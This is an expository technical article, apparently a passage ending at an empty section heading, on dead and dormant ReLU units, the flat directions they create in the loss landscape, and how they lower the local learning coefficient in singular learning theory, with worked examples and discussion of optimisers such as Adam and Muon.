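# Dead and dormant neurons as a source of flat directions in the loss landscape

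## Silent units, flat directions and the learning coefficient

A dead neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that outputs zero on every example in the data and continues to do so as training goes on. Dead neurons are common in networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), because a ReLU outputs exactly zero whenever its input falls below a threshold. Since a dead neuron adds nothing to the network's output, its weights can change without affecting the network's performance. Those weights therefore create flat directions in the loss landscape, the surface that gives the network's error at every setting of its weights. Flat directions are a main subject of singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. The theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient, gets smaller as a solution becomes flatter in this sense.

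The smallest network that shows all of this has two layers:

f(x) = Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j·x + b_j)

The input x is a list of numbers. Each hidden unit j is a ReLU unit, which takes a weighted sum of these numbers using its incoming weights w_j, adds a bias b_j, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network multiplies each unit's output by an outgoing weight a_j and adds up the products. θ is the list of all the weights and biases, and d is its length.

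Training begins with random values for θ and a set of n examples, each an input x_i with a desired output y_i. The loss L_n(θ) is the average error on those examples, for instance the mean of (y_i − f(x_i))². Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and moves all the parameters a small step downhill with the update θ ← θ − η∇L_n(θ), where the learning rate η sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual version, estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, which makes the path noisy.

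### Dead, dormant and sparsely active units

*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro et al., 2024) defines a unit as inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and as dead if it becomes inactive during training and remains so. Whether a unit is dead therefore depends on the dataset, and showing that it is dead requires more than one training checkpoint.

"Dormant" is a looser term than "dead" and comes from reinforcement learning. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) counts a unit as dormant when its average activation, divided by the average for its layer, is at or below a threshold τ. A dormant unit may still be faintly active, unless τ = 0, in which case only units that are silent on all the data qualify.

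A sparsely active unit is silent on most inputs and responds to a few, perhaps strongly. Four units that each take a single number as input show how these cases differ. The data are x = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Unit | Output formula | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | max(0, x − 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Sparsely active | max(0, 15.2x − 53.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
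| Dormant | max(0, 0.04x) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| Dead, if it stays so | max(0, x − 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer's average is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing, and at τ = 0.1 the last two units both count as dormant. The sparsely active unit scores well above the threshold, although it is silent on three out of four inputs. The dormant unit is never silent, and with a large enough outgoing weight it could affect the output considerably. An input of x = 6 would activate the dead unit, but the data contains no input that large.

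Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, cite earlier findings that only a small fraction of a large language model's hidden units is active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). They pushed sparsity above 99%, with negligible effect on performance, by adding a mild penalty on activations to the training loss. This percentage counts zeros across all units and inputs, so it does not show how many of the zeros come from dead units. In the table, 7 of the 16 activations are zero, and four of those belong to one dead unit. ReLU and its relatives produce exact zeros, but many recent language models use smoother activation functions. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, point out that methods relying on exact zeros do not carry over directly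 to these models. For such networks, one has to choose a tolerance below which a unit counts as silent.

### Flat directions

In a space with one axis for each of the d parameters, a flat direction is one along which the loss does not change. Each of the dead unit's three parameters in the table provides one. The outgoing weight multiplies zero on every input, so changing it never affects the loss. The bias can rise from −5 to −4 before the unit begins to respond at x = 4, or the incoming weight can grow from 1 to 1.25 with the bias fixed at −5. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) lists dead ReLUs among common sources of flatness and describes the same asymmetry, in which the outgoing weights can vary without limit but the incoming ones can vary only until the unit switches on.

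The outgoing weights of the other units do affect the output. Raising the outgoing weight of the sparsely active unit by 0.1 shifts the network's output at x = 4 by 0.76, which normally changes the loss even though the other three outputs stay the same. The same change to the dormant unit shifts the output by at most 0.016. That direction is nearly flat, and whether it can be treated as flat depends on the precision of the measurement.

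Live ReLU units have a flat direction too. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling symmetry holds for any data and almost everywhere in weight space, whereas the extra freedom of a dead unit depends on the data and the current weights. A ReLU network is therefore somewhat degenerate even without dead units, meaning that the loss has directions at its minima that are flat or flatter than quadratic.

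### The local learning coefficient

Counting flat directions would miss the second kind, where the loss does rise but very slowly. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, handle both at once by measuring volume. Take a minimum θ* and a small ball around it, and let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss exceeds its minimum by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

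V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The whole number m, the multiplicity, is often 1, and then the logarithm disappears and V(ε) is simply proportional to ε^λ. A small λ means that the low-loss region shrinks slowly as the standard gets stricter, so a relatively large share of the nearby settings is still acceptable. Lau and colleagues also give a reading in terms of information: once the tolerance is small, halving it costs about λ extra bits to specify where the acceptable weights are.

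For a single parameter w with loss w², the loss is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1/2. Multiplying the loss by 100 makes the curvature 100 times larger and the interval ten times shorter, but it does not change the exponent, so the LLC does not measure curvature. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4.

Now suppose there are two parameters and the loss is w₁², which does not depend on w₂. If w₂ ranges from −1 to 1, the region with loss below ε is a strip of area 4ε^(1/2), and λ = 1/2. If the loss were w₁² + w₂² instead, the region would be a disc of area πε, and λ would be 1.

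In the regular case, the loss rises quadratically in every direction and λ = d/2, half the parameter count. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, describe the coefficient for simple cases like this as a sum in which each independent quadratic direction contributes 1/2, each quartic one 1/4, and an unused one nothing. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain that if every parameter either contributes a quadratic term or has no effect, λ is half the number of parameters that contribute. They add that 2λ should replace the parameter count in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between statistical models.

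The sum no longer applies when parameters multiply each other. The loss w₁²w₂² is zero along both axes, so its minima form a cross, and all second derivatives vanish at the centre. Inside the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the low-loss area is 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Networks contain such products because outgoing weights multiply what the incoming weights produce. The products matter most for a collapsed unit, whose incoming and outgoing weights have all shrunk to zero. Shirodkar (2026), in *Measuring Dead Directions*, calls this configuration "node-death" and notes that singular learning theory treats it as the standard singularity of two-layer networks. A dead unit need not be collapsed, since its weights can be large as long as its weighted sum stays below zero on the data.

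### Why a Bayesian learner favours a low coefficient

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one θ. It starts with a prior, a spread of probability φ(θ) over all settings, and after n examples it reweights each setting by exp(−nL_n(θ)), where the loss is now a negative log likelihood. (Squared error qualifies, up to constants, if the noise in the outputs is Gaussian.) The free energy F_n of a region is minus the logarithm of the total weight in that region, so a low free energy means a high probability. For a neighbourhood of a minimum θ*, Watanabe's formula gives, to leading order,

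F_n ≈ nL_n(θ*) + λ log n

The second term comes from the volume law. After n examples, settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n have negligible weight. The total weight is therefore roughly exp(−nL_n(θ*)) times the volume V(1/n), which scales as n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this total gives the formula.

Between two solutions with the same loss, the one with the lower λ is more probable, and its advantage grows with the number of examples, n. A difference of 1/2 in λ makes it about √n times as probable, which is a factor of a thousand for a million examples. When the losses differ, the more probable solution depends on n. Suppose one solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 5. At n = 1,000, its better fit counts for 10 in its favour and its extra complexity for about 35 against it, so the simpler solution is more probable. At n = 10,000, the figures are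 100 and 46, so the more complex solution is more probable. The crossover is near n = 4,200.

Two gaps separate this theorem from ReLU networks in practice. First, gradient descent is not Bayesian updating, and Lau and colleagues say that the role of the LLC in steering learning has a rigorous basis only in the Bayesian case, though they suspect that it extends further. Second, the usual proofs assume analytic functions, which agree with their Taylor series near each point, and max(0, z) is not analytic because it has a corner at zero. Recent theory often keeps that assumption. For example, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives its bounds for real-analytic activation functions. The definition by volume still makes sense for ReLU networks, and Lau and colleagues note that the technical conditions are sufficient but not necessary for many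 of the results.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ from a random walk that starts at a checkpoint θ*. The procedure, called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, takes small gradient steps, adds Gaussian noise to each, and pulls the weights gently back towards θ* to keep them from reaching another solution. The estimate is nβ times the difference between the average loss along the walk and the loss at θ*, with β usually set to 1/log n. Where the landscape is very flat, the noise moves the weights without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. In the one-parameter cases above, a perfect sampler without the pull towards θ* gives exactly the right values of 1/2 for w², 1/4 for w⁴ and 0 for a parameter that has no effect. Lau and colleagues also obtained accurate estimates for models of up to 100 million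 parameters on deep linear networks, which have no activation function and whose true coefficients are known. Hitchcock and Hoogland later found that accuracy depends on the sampling algorithm, its step size and the degeneracy of the point, and that the plain version of the method gives estimates that are too low at the most degenerate points. The estimate is also a single number, which, as Shirodkar notes, does not show where in the network the flatness lies.

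### Reading structure from the coefficient

Some researchers nevertheless treat changes in that number as signs of changing structure inside the network. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. It had only attention layers, so it had no hidden units of the kind described here. Most of its stages coincided with recognisable developments. It first learned which token tends to follow which, then learned common longer sequences, and then formed an attention circuit that helps it predict from earlier text. Hoogland and colleagues call this preliminary evidence of a link and leave the question of cause to future work.

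Their other model learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. Its estimated LLC fell markedly over two late stages of training, while the model's performance on typical inputs kept improving. During the same stages, many weights in the final normalisation layer, which rescales the network's internal signals, went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall, because the zeroed weights make the output insensitive to many other parameters.

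If one oversized gradient step pushes a ReLU unit below its threshold, the silent unit leaves weights free to vary, which may lower the learning coefficient even if nothing about the task favored silencing the unit. A falling coefficient therefore does not necessarily mean that the network has found a simpler way to do its task.

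## How a unit dies and why it rarely recovers

Gradient descent changes a weight only if the loss has a nonzero slope with respect to it, and that slope is zero for the weights of a silent ReLU unit. Let z = w·x + b be the unit's weighted sum on one example, a its outgoing weight, and δ the slope of the loss on that example with respect to the network's output. By the chain rule, the example contributes the following terms to the gradient.

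| Parameter | If z > 0 | If z < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight a | δ·z | 0 |
| Incoming weights w | δ·a·x | 0 |
| Bias b | δ·a | 0 |

If z is negative on every example, all three gradients are exactly zero on every batch, however large the network's errors are. In a deeper network, δ becomes a longer chain of slopes, but it still multiplies the same zeros. A dead unit gets no gradient because the loss is flat along its parameters.

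### A step that is too large

A single gradient step can put a working unit into this state. Take the one-unit network f(x) = a·max(0, wx + b) and the inputs x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a target of x/2 for each. The starting weights are w = 1, b = 0 and a = 1, so the outputs are twice the targets. The gradient of the mean squared error is 7.5 for w, 2.5 for b and 7.5 for a. The table shows the result of one step at two learning rates.

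| | w | b | a | Weighted sums at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.875 |
| After, η = 0.05 | 0.625 | −0.125 | 0.625 | 0.5, 1.125, 1.75, 2.375 | 0.14 |
| After, η = 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1, −1.5, −2, −2.5 | 1.875 |

At η = 0.05 the loss falls by more than 90%. At η = 0.2 the step overshoots, so w turns negative and the unit outputs zero on all four inputs. Its gradients are then zero, so training stops, even though w = 0.5, b = 0 and a = 1 would fit the data perfectly. In this example, any learning rate above about 0.123 kills the unit at the first step.

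In a similar experiment, Liu (2026) used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, to train a network with one hidden unit to reproduce max(0, x) for inputs between −1 and 1 (*Training dynamics of A Single ReLU Neuron*). At a learning rate of 0.2 the loss reached zero. At 0.4 the unit died, and the network could at best output a constant, with a loss of 0.1. The unit also stayed dead when its bias started below −1, which makes the weighted sum negative over the whole input range. With SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that keeps a small slope below zero, the loss eventually reached zero, but only after a very long stretch with almost no progress.

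The same overshoot occurs in sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a language model's internal signals as combinations of a few learned features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that very high learning rates pushed more features below zero in a single step. When the experimenters froze the bias, the features that ReLU had silenced did not change at all during training, as expected with zero gradients.

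A unit that is rarely active also learns slowly. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, analysed a single ReLU unit with random Gaussian inputs. Near the optimum, in most directions of weight space, the average error is multiplied by about 1 − ηp at each step, where p is the probability that the unit is active. A unit that is active on 5% of inputs therefore needs about ten times as many steps as one that is active on half of them. Some units that look dead in a short run may only be learning slowly.

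### Weight decay and shifting inputs

A dead unit's own gradient is zero, so it can recover only if something else changes its weights or inputs. Momentum can do this briefly, because an optimiser that averages past gradients keeps moving the weights for some steps after the gradient vanishes. After that, only weight decay or changes in earlier layers can revive the unit.

Weight decay multiplies the weights by a factor slightly below one at every step, whatever the gradient. If the factor applies equally to the incoming weights and the bias, it cannot revive a dead unit, because the weighted sum shrinks but keeps its sign. The dead unit in the last row of the table would drift towards w = b = a = 0 and become a collapsed unit. But many training recipes exempt biases from decay, so a dead unit with a positive bias can recover. With w = −1 and b = 0.5, the weighted sums on the same four inputs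 range from −0.5 to −3.5. Once w rises above −0.5, the unit responds to x = 1 again, which takes about 700 steps if the decay is 0.1% per step. Decay cannot revive a dead unit with a negative bias, because its weighted sum approaches the bias as w shrinks.

Changes in earlier layers can revive a dead unit even if its own weights stay the same. The dead unit among the four compared earlier, max(0, x − 5), would become active again if the layer below began to output a 6. Units in the first layer cannot be revived this way, because their input is the data itself.

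In practice, few dead units seem to recover permanently. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tracked the units of a ResNet-18, a convolutional image network, as it trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. With Adam, over 99% of the units that died never revived. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) plus momentum, about 75% of the units that died were still dead at the end of training. Most revivals under SGD came when the learning rate dropped, and most of the revived units soon died again.

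### Death at initialisation

Some units are silent before training starts. Initialisation usually draws the weights from a distribution that is symmetric about zero, so a set of weights and its negative are equally likely. On any given input, a unit is therefore silent with probability 1/2. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, use this symmetry to bound the probability P(n, k) that a whole network of k layers with n units each starts alive, meaning that its last layer still responds to some input:

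(1 − 2^(−n))^k ≤ P(n, k) ≤ (1 − 2^(−n²−n))^(k−1)

The lower bound is the probability that one particular input passes through every layer. A layer blocks that input only if all n units output zero for it, which has probability 2^(−n). For the upper bound, every layer after the first receives only non-negative inputs, because ReLU never outputs a negative number. Such a layer is dead if all n² weights and n biases are negative.

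With 100 layers of 5 units each, the lower bound is about 0.04. With 14 units per layer, it exceeds 0.99. In Rister and Rubin's simulations, the true probability quickly approached the lower bound as networks got deeper. Death of an entire network is therefore a risk for deep, very narrow networks, but hardly for networks with thousands of units per layer. Rister and Rubin also note that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, let signals bypass a dead layer.

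Individual units can start dead in a network that is otherwise alive. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) considers a unit in the second layer or later, with n units in the layer below. If all n incoming weights and the bias are negative, the weighted sum is negative for every possible output of the layer below. Small changes to the weights do not alter this, so the unit is stably inactive. Each of the n + 1 signs is negative with probability 1/2, so the probability that the unit is stably inactive is at least 1/2^(1+n). This lower bound is about 1 in 2,000 for n = 10, but less than 1 in 10^300 for n = 1,000. Grigsby and colleagues call the resulting bound for whole networks extremely weak unless the layers are narrow or the depth far exceeds the width. The lower bound on the probability that a network contains at least one such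 unit is about 0.05 for ten layers of ten units, but less than 0.0002 for twenty layers of twenty.

That bound covers units that are silent on every possible input. To count as dead, a unit only has to be silent on the actual data, which is much more likely if the data occupy a small region far from zero. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) measures this with the offset, which is the distance from zero to the centre of a layer's inputs divided by their spread. When the offset is very large, the inputs are close to being a single point, and a unit's boundary is usually far from it. By the symmetry argument, about half of the units then start out silent on all the data, and the other half active on all of it.

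Norton studied agents that learn to play Atari games. Their first layers, called the encoder, have random weights that never change and turn each screen into 3,136 numbers, which feed a layer of 64 ReLU units. Most of a Pong screen is a bright, unchanging background, and the median offset was 27.54, compared with 0.904 for activations that Norton took from the language model GPT-2. Only 3 to 6 of the 64 units were alive after training. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, 59 to 63 units stayed alive. The game and the encoder were the same in both cases, so the task did not require those units to be dead. Norton leaves open how many units died before training, but a symmetric initialisation accounts for no more than half of the layer on average, so many of the others probably died later. The size of the inputs changed along with their offset, and Norton did not separate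 the two effects.

Dead units at initialisation also limit how far training can lower the loss, at least in principle. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, consider first-layer units that are silent on the whole region in which the data lie. These units have zero gradients from the start, so SGD, momentum and Adam leave them unchanged. Do and colleagues prove that if a network has at least three such units, the lowest loss it can reach is strictly above the minimum for the full architecture. As the first layer gets wider, the probability of having at least three approaches one, and so does the probability that training misses the global minimum. The theorem assumes that even the best weights leave some error, so it does not cover networks large enough to fit their data perfectly. Do and colleagues also stress that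 training may still end at a loss close to the minimum.

### Noise that stops at the boundary

Units that start alive can die without any unusually large step. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues compare the process to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper in physics who lets molecules through a door in only one direction. The random choice of examples in each batch makes a live unit's weights jitter. If the unit becomes inactive as a result, its gradient vanishes and the jitter stops, so nothing reactivates it.

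Their simplest model is a random walk that starts at a distance w₀ from the boundary and halts for good when it arrives there. The probability that the unit is still alive after time t is

P(alive) = erf(w₀ / √(2ηt))

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. When ηt equals w₀², the probability is 68%, and when ηt is a hundred times larger, it is 8%. Given enough time the walk always reaches the boundary. Real networks depart from the model in that the gradients and their noise fade as the network comes to fit its data, and deaths then level off.

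To test the role of noise, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. In one run they subtracted the full gradient from the gradient of each single-example batch, so that only the noise remained. This noise killed about as many units as ordinary SGD. Plain Gaussian noise, which also changes the weights of dead units, left far fewer dead because it revived some of them. When they added Gaussian noise only to the weights of live units, dead units accumulated again, so it matters a great deal whether the noise reaches dead units.

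Over a long enough time, though, even plain Gaussian noise may make neurons inactive. In *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) calculated the distribution that a network's weights settle into under gradient descent with constant Gaussian noise and a vanishingly small penalty on large weights. In ReLU networks this distribution favours inactive neurons, because the set of weights that leaves a neuron inactive grows fastest in volume as the penalty goes to zero. In the extreme case, which they call "heat death", almost all of the probability falls on networks that output zero. This does not contradict the experiment with the digits, because the result describes an equilibrium that a training run of ordinary length may not come near.

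In the ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 with Adam, the number of dead units jumped early in training and then changed little. The network has 3,904 convolutional filters, each of which applies the same weights at every position in an image and counts as one unit here. A significant fraction of them died, especially at high learning rates. Smaller batches, which make the gradient noisier, also increased the number of dead units. Wider networks lost a larger share of their units but still ended with more live ones.

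More units also died under stronger regularisation, a penalty on the size of the weights. One reason is that smaller weights keep a unit's weighted sums closer to zero, where a small change is enough to make them all negative. The ResNet also has normalisation layers, which rescale each unit's weighted sum to mean 0 and variance 1, multiply it by a learned scale γ and add a learned offset β. If the rescaled sums lie between −3 and 3, the unit is dead when β is below −3|γ|. A penalty on γ alone can therefore kill the unit by shrinking γ while β stays slightly negative.

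Dufort-Labbé and colleagues used these findings to prune networks, making them smaller. They deliberately encourage units to die by penalising γ and adding a little noise to the live units, and they delete units as they die. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a ResNet-50 that had lost 62% of its units in this way classified 71.5% of test images correctly, compared with 75.0% for the full network.

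### What the optimiser adds

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found markedly different numbers of dead units under Adam and under SGD with momentum, and they attribute the additional deaths to Adam's settings. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. For a unit that is almost silent, both averages are close to zero. When a gradient arrives, Adam's usual settings add 10% of it to the first average and 0.1% of its square to the second. The resulting step is 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 times the learning rate, however small the gradient was. If no further gradient follows, the weight keeps moving while the first average decays, and it travels about 32 times the learning rate in total. This is consistent with what Dufort-Labbé and colleagues suspect, that a few noisy updates can move such units a long way.

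Having many inputs can also make a unit's weighted sum shift further in one step, because the changes to its weights add up if they all push the sum in the same direction. With 3,136 inputs of size 1 and a learning rate of 0.0003, changing each weight by the learning rate can shift the sum by 0.94. Norton proposes this as a second cause of death in the Atari agents, on weaker evidence than for the offset. Dividing the layer's learning rate by 49 left 36 to 46 units alive in the game Breakout, compared with 9 to 26 without the change, but those agents scored lower, perhaps because the smaller steps slowed their learning.

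Optimisers also differ in how they apply weight decay. Some add a penalty to the loss, so Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest, while AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues got more dead units from the penalty than from separate decay of the same strength. Shirodkar found that spare units collapsed under every optimiser tested when the targets were noise-free. With noisy targets, the collapse persisted under SGD and mostly persisted under Adam with the penalty, but under AdamW the network fitted the noise and no unit collapsed.

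Muon, a newer optimiser that several developers use for large language models, can deprive units of updates while they are still active. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) explains how. Each row of a hidden layer's weight matrix holds the incoming weights of one unit. Muon collects recent gradients in a matrix M of the same shape and factorises it as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains M's singular values, the strengths of its independent directions. It then sets every singular value to one, which leaves UVᵀ as the update.

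In a square matrix, this gives every unit an update of the same size. If the rows of M are (1, 0) and (0, 0.01), the update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the second unit gets as large an update as the first despite its tiny gradient. In a tall matrix, with more units than inputs, the rows cannot all have length one. If M has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0), the update is almost the same as M, and the third unit's update is only about 1% as large as the others'. Dewulf and colleagues prove that the squared length of a row in the update, which they call its leverage score, is at most the squared length of that row in M divided by the square of M's smallest singular value. A unit with persistently small gradients therefore gets small updates, so it keeps contributing little and receiving small gradients.

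In language models with 340 million and 1.1 billion parameters, training with Muon produced two groups of units, one with leverage scores near the average and one with scores near zero. The near-zero group formed early and did not recover. Rescaling the rows of the update to equal length eliminated this group and improved the smaller model's loss from 2.591 to 2.561. Because the rescaling changes the updates of all units, the gain may not come only from the units that would otherwise have had near-zero scores.

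Most of these models use gated units, which multiply two weighted sums after passing one of them through a smooth function such as SiLU. Such a unit is "dead" when its contribution and its updates are close to zero. A version with squared ReLUs showed the same pattern.

Dewulf and colleagues then examined two published models whose developers had used Muon. They froze the weights, fed in text, and accumulated gradients for 1,000 steps. They counted a unit as dead on a dataset if it met two conditions:

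- its leverage score was below 1% of the layer's average in both of its incoming weight matrices;
- its average activation was below 5% of the layer's median.

In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, 5,633 of 524,288 hidden units (about 1%) were dead on a dataset of educational web pages. They were concentrated in the early layers, and after the tenth layer the share of dead units stayed below 0.1%. Laguna-XS.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small subnetworks. In its first layer, which is an ordinary one, about 28% of the units were dead (2,341 of 8,192). The small subnetworks have wide matrices rather than tall ones, and Dewulf and colleagues found no dead units in them, as their theory predicts. In both models, over 99% of the dead units were dead on every dataset tested, including code and mathematics, so it is unlikely that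 they activate only on a particular kind of text.

Dewulf and colleagues present these counts as preliminary. They chose the two thresholds because these had worked in their own models. They used substitute datasets because they knew of no Muon model with both open weights and open training data. In the later layers of Rnj-1, they also found a fair number of units with low leverage but large activations, which the second condition excludes. Above all, they studied finished models and could not follow the units through training, so they could not easily tell a dead unit from one that represents a stable feature and no longer needs to change.

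## How much a dead unit lowers the learning coefficient

At a regular minimum, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of parameters. A parameter that cannot affect the loss does not count toward this total, so a dead unit lowers λ by about half the number of its weights and biases. The exact figure needs a small correction for the rescaling symmetry.

### Counting the parameters in use

In a network with p inputs, one hidden layer of ReLU units and q outputs, each hidden unit has p incoming weights, a bias and q outgoing weights, for a total of p + q + 1 parameters. If the unit is in use, small changes to these parameters alter the network's outputs in every direction except along the rescaling symmetry. The other p + q directions contribute 1/2 each to λ, so the unit adds (p + q)/2. Each output bias adds another 1/2.

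A dead unit adds nothing to the learning coefficient, because none of its p + 1 + q parameters affects the loss. The table shows the calculation for a network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output with a bias.

| | 20 units in use | 15 in use, 5 dead | The 5 dead units deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 241 | 241 | 181 |
| Parameters of dead units | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Rescaling directions of live units | 20 | 15 | 15 |
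| Directions that affect the loss | 221 | 166 | 166 |
| λ | 110.5 | 83 | 83 |
| Half the parameter count, minus λ | 10 | 37.5 | 7.5 |

Each dead unit lowers λ by 5.5 compared with the same unit in use. The network with five dead units has the same λ as the network with only the 15 live units. Each dead unit therefore widens the gap between λ and half the parameter count, by 6 in this example.

In a deeper network, p and q become the widths of the layers below and above. A dead unit between two layers of 1,000 units lowers λ by 1,000. Two dead units in neighbouring layers lower λ by slightly less than the sum of their separate reductions, because the weight between them counts only once. With layers of 10, 20, 20 and 1 units, one dead unit in the first hidden layer lowers λ by 15 and one in the second lowers it by 10.5, but together they lower it by 25 rather than 25.5.

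These numbers apply to squared error at a realisable minimum, where the network reproduces the function that generated the data, apart from noise. The excess loss of a nearby setting of the weights is then the average squared difference between its outputs and those at the minimum. This loss grows quadratically with any weight change that alters the outputs to first order.

Few trained networks are at a realisable minimum, so Bushnaq and colleagues propose replacing the training loss with a "behavioural loss", the average squared difference from the trained network's own outputs on the data. The trained weights minimise this loss by construction, so the count can be applied to any checkpoint. The resulting λ is at least as high as the one for the training loss, because two settings of the weights can have the same training loss and still compute different functions.

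The count also assumes that the live units add no further degeneracy. A unit that is active on every input violates this assumption because it is a linear function of the input, so the output bias can cancel any change in its constant term. Two units that switch on at the same boundary also violate it. With one output, there must also be at least 221 examples for all 221 directions to affect the loss.

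### Why the coefficient equals that of the pruned network

The volume definition of λ gives the equality without the assumptions about the form of the loss. It requires only that the dead unit has a margin, meaning that its weighted sum is below zero by at least some fixed amount on all the data.

Take again the dead unit max(0, x − 5) and the inputs x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Let the incoming weight vary between 0.9 and 1.1, the bias between −5.5 and −4.5, and the outgoing weight over any interval of length 2. The weighted sum never exceeds 1.1 × 4 − 4.5 = −0.1, so the unit stays silent throughout this box and the loss does not depend on where in the box its parameters are. The box has volume 0.2 × 1 × 2 = 0.4. The volume of low-loss settings is therefore

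V(ε) = 0.4 × V_pruned(ε)

where V_pruned(ε) is the low-loss volume for the network with the unit deleted. The factor 0.4 changes the constant in the volume law but leaves the exponent λ and the multiplicity m as they were.

On a finite dataset, a unit has a margin whenever its weighted sum is strictly negative on every example. If the inputs can be arbitrarily large, as with a Gaussian distribution, a first-layer unit with nonzero incoming weights fires on some of them, even if very rarely, so the argument does not cover it.

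At equal loss, the solution with five dead units has a free energy 27.5 log n lower than one that uses all 20 units. With 1,000 examples the difference is 190, so the solution that uses all 20 must have a loss lower by 0.19 per example to be equally probable under the Bayesian posterior. With 100,000 examples, about 0.003 per example is enough. Deleting the five dead units changes the free energy only by an amount that does not grow with n, so λ is the same whether they are dead or deleted.

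### Functional dimension

Linear algebra provides an independent check. The derivatives of the network's outputs on a batch of inputs with respect to its parameters form a matrix with one row per output and one column per parameter. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the outputs. Grigsby and colleagues call this rank the batch functional dimension. The functional dimension is the largest such rank over all finite batches.

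They prove that the functional dimension is at most the parameter count minus the degrees of freedom that come from rescaling. For the network with 20 hidden units, this bound is 241 − 20 = 221, which is twice 110.5. One of their examples is a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, which has 7 parameters and a functional dimension of 5. It computes a function made of three straight pieces, with slopes −1, 1 and 2 and bends at x = 2.5 and x = 4. Three slopes, two bends and a height describe this function, but only five of these six quantities can vary independently, because the middle slope is always the sum of the outer two.

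If a unit is silent on an input, the network's output there has zero derivative with respect to each of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Grigsby and colleagues use this to show that the rank of the Jacobian on a single input is at most the number of parameters left after removing the silent units. If a unit is silent on the whole batch, its columns in the batch Jacobian are all zero, so deleting them does not change the rank. Five dead units thus reduce the batch functional dimension from 221 to 166.

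The lower functional dimension holds only on the batch, because a first-layer unit with a nonzero incoming weight responds to some possible input, even if the data contain none like it. Over all possible inputs, the network with five dead units can still have a functional dimension of 221. The learning coefficient λ corresponds to the lower figure because the loss depends only on the data.

Bushnaq and colleagues relate this rank to λ. At the minimum of a squared behavioural loss, the matrix of second derivatives consists of products of the same output derivatives, so it has the same rank. λ is at least half this rank, with equality if the loss is exactly flat in all the remaining directions, or more generally if the minima form a smooth surface with as many dimensions as there are remaining directions.

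*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) lists several sources of freedom beyond rescaling besides stably inactive units. One is a pair of units in consecutive layers that are never active on the same input. The weight between them can change freely, because on every input either the lower unit or the upper unit outputs zero. At an otherwise regular minimum, each such pair would lower λ by 1/2 without any unit being dead. In the paper's experiments on randomly initialised networks, extra freedom of this general kind became more common with depth and less common as width and input dimension grew together. The simple count is therefore most reliable for wide, shallow networks.

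### A check in the toy model of superposition

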